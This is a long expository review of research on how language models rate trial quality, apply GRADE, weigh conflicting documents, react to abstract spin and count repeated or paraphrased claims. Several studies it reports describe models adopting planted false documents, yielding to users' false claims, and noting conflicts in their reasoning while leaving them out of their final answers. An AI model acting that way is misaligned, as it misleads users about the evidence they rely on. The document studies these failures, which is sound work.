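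Models can have difficulty rating risk of bias even when they are given the relevant passages. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports a test in which GPT-5-mini received passages that people had selected from 128 observational studies, along with the rating tool's questions and guidance. The model matched the agreed human rating 64.5% of the time, while individual people matched it 87.5% to 91.4% of the time. The human figures may be too high if the same people helped settle the agreed ratings.

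Some reviewers already use 2026 models for this work. *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults*, a review of drugs given before inserting a breathing tube, used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the data. A language model drafted the risk-of-bias ratings and an author reviewed them, but people rated the certainty of the evidence. In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, two authors completed their own RoB 2 ratings before looking at those from several Claude models, so the models could not influence their first judgements.

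### Certainty ratings from fixed rules

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that applies an adapted version of GRADE. It bases imprecision on the number of participants and inconsistency on I², and also uses risk of bias and a score for how well the reviewers conducted their review. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its certainty rating matched the human one 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

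URSE was 97% accurate on the number of participants, 90% on I², 98% on the review's own quality and 73% on risk of bias. If errors on these four items were independent and any one of them made the final rating wrong, the final rating would be right about 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.73). Neither assumption is quite true, so the close match with the actual 63.2% may be partly luck. But the calculation suggests that risk of bias, the item that depends most on judgement, caused most of the disagreement.

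Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) got far better agreement with another set of rules in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*. The rules covered risk of bias, indirectness and inconsistency. They were applied to two network meta-analyses, which combine trials of many treatments so that reviewers can also compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. Two raters then confirmed or changed each suggested rating. Across 374 comparisons, their final decision matched the rules' overall rating at least 96% of the time.

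Most of those comparisons were easy: 292 had only one study, so there were no results to conflict, and the rules matched the raters every time. The 96% figure comes from the other 82 comparisons. The raters could see the suggested rating before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Both systems apply fixed rules, so the gap between 63% and 96% reflects how they were tested rather than better software. Kamso's rules started from ratings of each study's risk of bias and indirectness, and two reviewers had already agreed on the indirectness ratings. The rules then only had to combine the ratings in a way the team had chosen in advance. URSE's developers compared its output with the ratings of many Cochrane teams, none of whom had agreed to its cut-offs. A team can have good reason to discount a high I², as in the knee replacement trials.

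The contrast suggests that most of the judgement in GRADE goes into rating the individual studies and setting thresholds, after which much of the process is mechanical.

Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, show how far the mechanical part can go. Their method requires thresholds that separate trivial, small, moderate and large effects, for both benefit and harm. Software then pools the trials twice and counts how many thresholds each confidence interval crosses:

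**levels down for imprecision = thresholds crossed by the fixed-effect interval**

**levels down for inconsistency = thresholds crossed by the random-effects interval − thresholds crossed by the fixed-effect interval**

The subtraction works because differences between the trials' true effects widen only the random-effects interval. In a comparison of two kinds of drug for panic disorder, the fixed-effect interval crossed no thresholds and the random-effects interval crossed two. The suggested rating is therefore two levels down for inconsistency and none for imprecision.

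This rule can produce ratings that differ sharply from published judgements. A review of glutamine supplements for critically ill adults estimated two fewer deaths per 1,000 people, with an interval from 61 fewer to 37 more. The fixed-effect interval crossed four thresholds and the random-effects interval crossed five, so the rule alone would rate the certainty of the evidence "very low". The reviewers hadn't rated it down for either reason. The rule's rating seems more accurate here, because such a wide interval leaves the effect on deaths very uncertain.

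Rules can also disagree. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues built a second rule for inconsistency from I² and the prediction interval, the range where a new study's effect would probably fall. This second rule gave the same number of levels as the counting rule only 59% of the time. They recommend the counting rule as a starting point and leave the final rating to a fuller assessment.

### What people still have to specify

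The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is building an official tool on similar principles. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe this tool, GRADErater, as a set of decision rules drawn from official GRADE guidance and validated by GRADE experts. Their principles for it include transparency and human oversight. They have a first version and are evaluating its rules and interface before seeking the group's formal approval. They plan to add generative AI features later.

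Gordon Guyatt, who led the *BMJ* series on Core GRADE, is working with colleagues on a separate AI tool. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) says reviewers will still have to specify and check a great deal, including the PICO question, the source for patients' risk without treatment, the threshold for rating certainty, the smallest important difference for each outcome and the choice between fixed-effect and random-effects analysis. Reviewers must also decide when an estimate is close enough to zero to call it "little or no effect", how much weight flawed trials can carry before they dominate the evidence, and which subgroups to examine.

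The invented heart failure trials show how much some of these choices matter. Each row changes one choice and leaves the trial results alone.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest important benefit (three blinded trials) | 5 fewer admissions per 1,000: high certainty of an important benefit | 10 fewer: moderate certainty |
| Risk without the drug (three blinded trials) | 120 per 1,000: 22 fewer admissions | 40 per 1,000: 8 fewer, so less than an important benefit of 10 |
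| Statistical model (all four trials) | Fixed effect: 14 to 40 fewer admissions | Random effects with REML and the Hartung-Knapp correction: 55 fewer to 5 more |

The answer to the first row depends on how patients value avoiding a hospital stay compared with taking a drug every day, so reading the trials more carefully can't settle it. The choice of statistical model is more technical, and a team could set a policy for software to follow. A language model could propose answers to everything on Guyatt's list, but someone should approve the thresholds before the results are known, for the same reason that reviewers write a protocol.

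Guyatt also wants the AI to justify each key decision so that a person can check it. He expects such tools to save a lot of time, but only if someone who understands GRADE well supervises them.

### Kurate

Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that appraises studies on a much larger scale. They used it to grade 4,347 medical papers, 3,913 of which reported randomised trials. For each paper, ordinary software first gathers related documents, such as the trial's registration and protocol. Language models then extract facts that require interpretation, such as which outcome was primary, and must link each fact to a specific passage or mark it as unavailable.

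Kurate scores each paper on eight dimensions, including selective reporting, statistical power and conflicts of interest, and combines the scores into a grade from A to F. It also checks for serious problems, such as compromised randomisation, that can rule out a paper whatever its grade. It then marks each paper "include", "exclude" or "flag", where "flag" means the paper needs caveats or a manual check.

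Vowels and Cummins illustrate this with SPRINT, a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, which received an A. Kurate found that the paper's primary outcome matched the registered one and that the trial had enrolled 9,361 people, against a planned 9,250. It lowered the score for causal identification because the paper was not fully explicit about blinding and concealment. Nyrhi's models couldn't properly compare papers with their registrations without the documents.

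A single grade still has the weakness of the old quality scales, because it combines different kinds of problem. One of these is low statistical power, which pooling already takes into account. A reviewer who also marked small trials down for a low Kurate grade would therefore penalize them twice for their size. Readers can avoid this by using the separate scores that Kurate reports alongside the grade.

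Vowels and Cummins compared Kurate's extractions with expert labels on 60 documents that they had not used to develop it. Kurate matched the experts on 91% of items from trial protocols and 79% of items from published results. It was weakest on some of the numbers a reviewer would need for pooling, and got only 19 of 30 confidence intervals right.

Kurate's scores, grades and decisions to include or exclude papers have not yet been validated, because no comparable set of expert judgements exists. Its decisions are strict. It excluded 53% of the papers, including 72 of the 280 it had graded A.

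## What makes a model side with one document over another?

Kurate and the GRADE tools use explicit questions to assess a study's quality. Someone who uses a research assistant usually asks only for the answer, so the model has to resolve any disagreement between the documents itself. To find out what influences the model, researchers give it conflicting documents, change one feature of one document, and measure how often the answer moves towards that document. Almost any edit can shift an answer a little, so careful experimenters also measure the effect of an edit that shouldn't matter and use that as a baseline.

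A cue that sways a model may be one that a systematic reviewer would use too, so its influence isn't necessarily bad. If experimenters don't know the correct answer, they can show what a model prefers but not whether that preference leads to errors.

### Relevance, references and tone

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using a dataset they called ConflictingQA. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions that web pages answer differently, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Another model turned each question into statements for "yes" and for "no", and they searched Google for both. Two language models then judged which answer each page supported. Wan and colleagues kept the pages on which the two models agreed and took from each the passage most similar to the question.

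They then showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, in both orders, and asked the question. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that passage's answer.

Wan and colleagues first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Reading difficulty and vocabulary size didn't correlate with it in any of the five models. Similarity to the question did in four of them. The exception was GPT-4, for which they had only 38 passages to analyse. But pages that stick to the question might also argue better, so they also tested the effect of editing the "yes" passages. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this baseline, adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. Opening the passage with a sentence that said which question it was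 about raised the win rate substantially.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important. The first claim is convincing. Reviewers also care about relevance, but they judge it by a study's patients, treatments and outcomes, which an added opening sentence doesn't change. Anyone can add such a sentence to a page whether the page's claim is true or false, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

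The second half is less clearly a fault. A language model inserted the references and was told to leave the content unchanged, so the edited passages contained no new evidence. References help a reviewer who can look them up, which these models couldn't do.

ConflictingQA also has no correct answers, so a high win rate can't count as a mistake. The models saw no web addresses or dates, which removed most of what they could have used to judge a source. Some of the conflicts weren't real. For example, one page on whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics warned about erythritol and another recommended xylitol, but both could be right.

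Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate each passage's credibility from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little to do with which passages the models sided with. At least for these older models, asking which sources they trusted was a poor way to find out which ones influenced their answers.

### Telling the model which sources are credible

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged true or false. They searched Google for each claim and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported it as true, while the BBC quoted Pogba calling such reports fake. The dataset, CONFACT, includes ratings of the sources' credibility.

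The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "yes" claims and the "no" claims, so poor performance on either group lowers the result. The table gives results for two of their three models, each answering from the five most relevant passages. The source descriptions and credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

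| Method | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: macro-F1 | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (calculated) | 79.5 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 44.3 |
| One answer per passage, then a majority vote | 79.9 | 46.0 | 79.5 | 45.8 |
| Direct answer | 71.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Direct answer, low-credibility sources removed | 71.5 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Direct answer, passages ranked partly by credibility | 67.8 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
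| Direct answer, source description beside each passage | 73.2 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.6 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with source descriptions | 78.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

The majority vote's high accuracy is misleading because Llama 3.1 answered "yes" to only two of the 611 claims, a count that can be worked out from the vote's two scores.

Credibility information helped most when the model could read a description of each source next to the passage from that source. Removing weak sources beforehand made almost no difference, and using credibility to rank passages made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single score leaves out detail found in the description, and that a credible outlet may not have the passage that answers the question.

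The gains are modest. Adding descriptions to the direct prompt raised both of Llama 3.1's scores by about two points, and asking it to reason step by step without the descriptions raised its accuracy by six points. Ge and colleagues mention a 10-point improvement in F1 for Llama 3.1, but their table shows no gain that large when the prompt is otherwise the same.

A reviewer would use an outlet's reputation only as a last resort, because it reveals little about any one report, just as the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s reputation couldn't settle which CPR trial to believe. Reviewers assess how each study reached its result, but a news story may have no study to assess, and then the outlet's record is better than nothing. People aren't reliable judges of that record either. CONFACT's annotators trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.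 *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models had a consistent order of preference among source types, though repetition could overturn it.

### The pull of the model's own prior

A document can also conflict with the answer a model would give without it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured which of the two answers models give. They collected 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a web page that contained the answer. They asked each model the question without the page, with the page, and with versions of the page in which they had changed the answer by a little or a lot.

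| | Followed a wrong page when its own answer was right | Followed a right page when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but Opus accepted half as many errors. A lower overall tendency to change its answers therefore doesn't explain Opus's advantage, since it would have led Opus to accept fewer corrections too.

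The further a page's answer was from the truth, the less likely models were to adopt it. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page, which gave the correct figure of 30 mg. It adopted 30 mg when shown the page, and it also adopted a false figure of 45 mg, but not one of 300 mg. Each 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer also made it 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the page's, depending on the subject.

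These are sensible cues. Reviewers also use background knowledge to catch errors, for instance when they distrust a very large effect from a small sample, though they don't discard a trial just because its result surprises them. A dose ten times the usual one looks like a misplaced decimal point. But distrusting surprising results would do harm on an open research question, where a surprising result may be the discovery.

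Whether a model should keep its own answer depends on how often it and the documents are right. Let p be the share of similar questions that the model gets right alone, and d the share of documents that are right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right this time, then

**odds that the model is right = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − d) ÷ d)**

A model that is right 90% of the time should keep its answer when it conflicts with documents that are right 80% of the time, because the odds are 2.25 to 1 in its favour. It should defer to documents that are right 98% of the time, because the odds are more than 5 to 1 in their favour. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly from memory, so it should nearly always follow the document on those questions.

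Wu and colleagues tried to improve the models' judgement by comparing how confident each model was in its answers with and without the page, and keeping the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. But the page was wrong in half of the scored cases, far more often than one would expect of a good reference work. The method also made GPT-4o reject more correct pages. By a rough calculation from their figures, it helps only if the page, not the model, is wrong in at least a quarter of their conflicts.

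Models in these experiments may defer to the text partly because they are told to. In their standard prompt, Wu and colleagues told the model to use the retrieved text. When they also told it to use its own judgement, it followed the text less.

Newer experiments separate the document's influence from the user's. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on commonsense and maths questions. Each question came with a right or wrong answer attributed to either the user or a document. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, but when its own answer was right, it resisted a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Whether the claim was attributed to the user or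 a document mattered much less when the claim mentioned details from the question.

Li and colleagues then trained one 8-billion-parameter model on examples of right, wrong and conflicting claims. It resisted wrong claims 67% of the time instead of 18%, but accepted correct ones only 65% of the time instead of 92%.

When a user makes a false claim, models seem to treat it as evidence and give it too much weight, rather than agreeing in order to please. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a user's false claim shifted a model's answers about equally whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see them. Models also followed the same claim when it came from other sources.

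The 2026 models still have this problem. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics. Every model could answer each question at least 80% of the time. When then given a false document written to support a plausible wrong answer, the models adopted its claim in most multiple-choice answers, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more often than the others. Only about a third of answers mentioned any conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers.

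In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a supplied document, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users therefore get the fewest warnings about the errors they are least likely to catch. The models assigned the plausibility scores, so experts might rank the documents differently.

This helps to explain why Mo and colleagues' models mostly accepted the trials of bowling balls and mustard gas. A prior protects a model only if the model applies it, and a trial report that looks orderly can be enough to keep the model from doing so.

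### Abstracts that oversell

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by stressing a favourable secondary outcome when the main one showed no significant benefit. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manual audits find spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

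For this cue, models can be compared directly with clinicians. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 300 clinicians, many of them authors or reviewers of trials, to read a cancer abstract with or without spin. All the abstracts reported non-significant main results. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

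In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models the same 30 pairs of abstracts and the same questions.

| | Extra benefit seen in the spun abstract (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.71 |
| Models, asked only about benefit | 3.38 |
| Models, given their own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Models, told correctly whether there was spin | 1.94 |
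| Models, asked to look for spin and then rate benefit | 1.14 |

All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians were. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that were good at spotting spin gave the spun abstracts higher ratings. Models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language for patients.

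An abstract has no single correct benefit score, but the two scores should be close because both versions describe the same trial. They needn't be identical, because the versions differ in more than tone. For a trial of cervical screening, the spun abstract reported a favourable subgroup and the neutral one gave the overall result, so their readers saw different numbers. The neutral versions aren't perfect either. One states that a breast cancer drug "was not more effective". The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the cancer progressed in the two groups, had a confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14, a range that includes a sizeable benefit.

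But the clinicians saw the same versions, so these flaws can't easily explain why models reacted nearly five times as strongly. The clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, which suggests some of them noticed the spin and discounted it.

A model can also produce a small gap by giving every treatment a low score. On the cervical screening pair, GPT-4o Mini gave scores of 7 and 3 when asked only about benefit, and 4 and 2 when asked to look for spin first. The second prompt halved the gap, partly by lowering both scores.

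Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, and giving models their own verdict on spin no longer helped. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions this time and may have been less thorough than the experts. No clinicians took part. All the models in both tests date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

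A systematic reviewer would extract the numbers from a paper and check it against its protocol, and wouldn't use the abstract's conclusion as evidence. A model that gets only an abstract can't do much of this. MedEvidence consists mostly of abstracts, so spin may have caused some of the errors there. Even without deliberate spin, abstracts tend to be worded more confidently than the full papers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section.

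### Reporting both sides

A model doesn't have to choose a side. It could tell the reader that the documents disagree, and Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how often it fails to. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow:

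**conflict count = conflicted claims ÷ all claims**

**conflict ratio = average over all claims of: contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)**

If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim contributes 0.25 to the second average. Lower scores are better. A claim that mentions the disagreement can score well, because a document that supports any part of the claim counts as supporting it.

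Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 write short reports from ConflictingQA's pages on 100 disputed questions. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted. Telling the models to hedge and to consider all perspectives lowered that share by at most two percentage points, and more detailed instructions raised it slightly for Qwen3. The figures probably overstate how one-sided the reports were, because the method can count each half of a balanced passage, such as "one study found a benefit" and then "another found none", as a separate conflicted claim.

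For GPT-5.4 Mini, the average conflict ratio was only 0.15. Since half of the claims were conflicted, less than 30% of the documents that took a side on a typical conflicted claim contradicted it. The model's claims therefore mostly agreed with the majority of its documents.

Showing models where documents conflict with their claims can improve their answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ordinary search results and 89.0% after it was shown which of its claims conflicted with the documents. A prompt that only told it to pay attention to the evidence accounted for nearly half of that gain.

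But ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so it would penalise reviewers who set aside a badly flawed trial and reported only the sound one that contradicted it. Its feedback can also mislead a model when most of the documents are wrong. One TruthfulQA question asks whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. Only importing and selling it are illegal. A model answered correctly at first, but changed its answer after seeing that several official-looking pages contradicted it.

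## Do models count repetitions and citations instead of weighing evidence?

GPT-5.4 Mini's reports in the ConflictScore experiment mostly agreed with the majority of their documents. That could be a mistake, but not necessarily, because the number of documents on each side is sometimes good evidence and sometimes almost worthless.

### When counting works

Counting works when reports are independent, about equally accurate, and right more often than not. Suppose each report is right with probability p, whether the claim is true or false, and let m be the number of reports for the claim minus the number against. Then

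**odds after = odds before × (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵐ**

If each report is right 60% of the time, five reports for a claim and three against raise its probability from 50% to 69%. The majority of nine such reports is right 73% of the time, but if each report is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time. Counting the CPR trials by significance failed for this reason.

The weight of evidence also depends on how accurate each report is. One report that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9. Five independent reports that contradict it, each right 60% of the time, have a combined ratio of 7.6, so the single report should outweigh them. Six such reports have a combined ratio of 11.4 and should outweigh the single report. If all six copy the same original, their combined ratio is only 1.5.

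Researchers can find out whether a model is counting by changing the number of documents without changing the evidence in them.

### Printing the same table twice

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things, so that no model could know the answer from training. Two tables might give different nationalities for the same invented person. Thirteen open-weight models chose between the tables, first with no sources named and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The researchers measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer.

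The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although a large audience is weak evidence that a particular report is accurate.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim that appeared more than once.

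| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users named above a single table | 6 |
| One user's table printed twice | 30 |
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 |

With two copies of the table, every model switched to the social media claim. This can be reasonable when the copies come from different users. If the government agency is right 90% of the time and the users are independent and right 75% of the time, the two sides are evenly matched. But the models made the mistake of responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it. Adding a second table without a second user changed the preference by 30 points, while adding a second user without a second table changed it by 6.

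Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Models rarely declined to answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an option for two tables with no named source, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, even though there was no reason to prefer either table.

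The test was artificial in that the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the conflicting answers were equally plausible. Repetition might influence a model less if the model could compare the sources before answering, or if one answer seemed less plausible than the other.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, to resist repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and recorded its answers to conflicts without repetition. They then trained a second copy to give those same answers when one of the tables appeared twice:

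**loss = 0.2 × (change in answers without repetition) + 0.8 × (change in answers with repetition)**

Both changes are measured from the original model's answers without repetition, so the first term keeps the model's existing source preferences from drifting and the second penalises any effect of the extra table. The training examples used newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. During the test, the trained model also received a prompt about credibility.

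| Percentage points | Original model | Trained model with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over an unattributed claim | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repeating the unattributed claim | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repeating the social media claim | 33.2 | 7.2 |

For unattributed claims, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the preference after one repetition. In the original model, one repetition turned a 30-point preference for the government's answer into a preference of about 16 points against it. The trained model still preferred the government's answer by about 12 points.

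Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that, in this experiment, software could have deleted the duplicate tables before the model saw them. Training would be more useful for copies that software can't easily recognise, but they didn't test those. The training examples also contained only copies, so they wouldn't teach the model to give more credit to an independent second report.

### Paraphrases against distinct documents

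On the web, repeated claims usually come in different words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested the effect of such repetition with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents. Naphade first asked each model a question without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed its answer, stopping when the answer changed or no more were available. The documents were all different in one condition and GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single document in the other.

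| Model | Answers changed: distinct | Answers changed: paraphrased | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns give the average number of documents needed to change the answer, counting only the cases where it changed. It took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change an answer, but paraphrases changed more answers overall.

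I wouldn't conclude from this that paraphrases are more persuasive than independent evidence. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, but GPT-4o can write any number of paraphrases. The distinct documents may often have run out first, giving the paraphrases more chances to change the answer. The figures also come from only 200 questions.

The number of paraphrases needed to change a model's answer is stronger evidence that models count repetitions. A reader who ignored copies would change their answer after the first version or not at all, so the average would be 1. The actual averages were 1.67 to 2.24, which means that the second and later versions often changed the answer despite containing no new evidence.

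When Naphade repeated the test starting with one document for each answer, the models changed their answers much less often. For Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases lost their influence faster than distinct documents did, though in some smaller models paraphrases still had more influence. Naphade therefore suggests that search systems deliberately retrieve dissenting documents.

Repetition doesn't always matter, either. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which models answered questions about fictional facts. Duplicates and paraphrases barely improved the answers, while more diverse documents improved them a lot. But the experiment didn't include deliberately misleading documents, and a copy can do the most damage when the documents conflict and the model has to choose.

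To test whether a model can report which document influenced it, Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing at random among nine documents. The test may be a little unfair, because when no document matters much, small fluctuations decide which one appears most influential. Even so, the model's answer was a poor guide to what had influenced it, as were the credibility ratings in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

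### Grouping records by origin

Liu and colleagues propose treating the passages that a search system gives a model the way reviewers treat several reports of one study. Software would group passages that share an origin, delete exact duplicates, and combine the rest of each group into one record for the model.

In this scheme, whether two records share an origin depends on the claim. Suppose two news articles take a survival figure from the same trial, but each reporter separately interviews patients about side effects. The articles count as one report about survival and two about side effects.

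Liu and colleagues tested how much grouping matters by changing only the boundaries between records, keeping the words and their order the same. They used four small open-weight models and two sets of disputed questions. Splitting 160 words from one document into four records raised the probability of the answer those words supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. For Qwen3 8B on the ConflictingQA questions, the rise and the fall were both 25 points, so the number of records had about the same effect whether the text came from one source or four.

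Some of this came from the formatting around each record, such as extra headings and numbers. In a stricter test, both versions had six slots and the same total length, but the text filled one slot in one version and four in the other. The effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. All 16 comparisons still went in the expected direction, although four were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Grouping can preserve useful detail. When Liu and colleagues added three more passages from the same document to a single record, the probability of the supported answer rose by 3 to 30 points. It can be reasonable to find a longer extract more convincing, because it may contain more evidence.

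Another test, closer to a marketing campaign, used 48 pairs of fictional products. One set of four records, written in different styles, restated the same three facts from one promotional brief. A second set of four described separate laboratory, consumer, endurance and repair data.

| Model | Gain from splitting the campaign into four records | Loss from merging the four independent tests |
|---|---|---|
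| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 27.4 points | 15.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | −4.4 points | 3.0 points |

Three of the models gave the campaign more weight when it was spread over four records, while Mistral gave it less. Qwen3 8B's figure for the independent tests hides a bigger problem, which is that the effect of merging them depended on the order of the records. Merging lost 41 points in one order and gained 50 in the reverse order. Counting records wouldn't produce that reversal, so it explains only part of the results.

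Some of these errors were hard to avoid because the product records didn't identify their authors or origins. A careful person might also have mistaken four versions of the brief for four reports. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the origins from the text alone, because independent and copied reports can contain exactly the same words. In their product test, software that looks for matching text missed every group of records from the same campaign. Software that compares meanings found them, but the researchers had written the records from templates, which probably made the task easier. On real documents, comparing meanings could also group independent reports together, since two laboratories that find the same thing may describe it in similar words. Merging those reports would discard the independent confirmation that reviewers want.

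### Citations can repeat a claim without testing it

Greenberg (2009) shows in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* that counting scientific citations can go badly wrong, even though each one comes from a researcher who presumably read the paper. He collected 242 papers that discussed whether β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up abnormally in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Only ten of the papers in his comparison had primary data on the question.

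| What is counted | Supporting the claim | Weakening or refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with primary data | 4 | 6 |
| Citations to those papers | about 201 | about 13 |
| All citations about the claim | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations from paper to paper | 220,553 | 28 |

All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy.

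Greenberg found no paper that refuted the critical data; authors ignored them. About 95% of the citation chains passed through four review articles from one research group, which directed readers towards the supporting papers. Some authors also misreported what their sources had found. One study detected no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only in a few fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Later papers also presented a related hypothesis, that the protein builds up before other damage appears, as fact without any new experiment. Nine of the 37 citations for it were to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

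When Greenberg simulated a literature in which every author who supported the claim also cited the comparable critical evidence, five of the six critical papers became authorities too. He studied only one claim, chosen partly for its importance to patients, so his work can't show how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a milder bias, with papers reporting harm from the plastics chemical bisphenol A 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that found none.

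### Citation counts and replication

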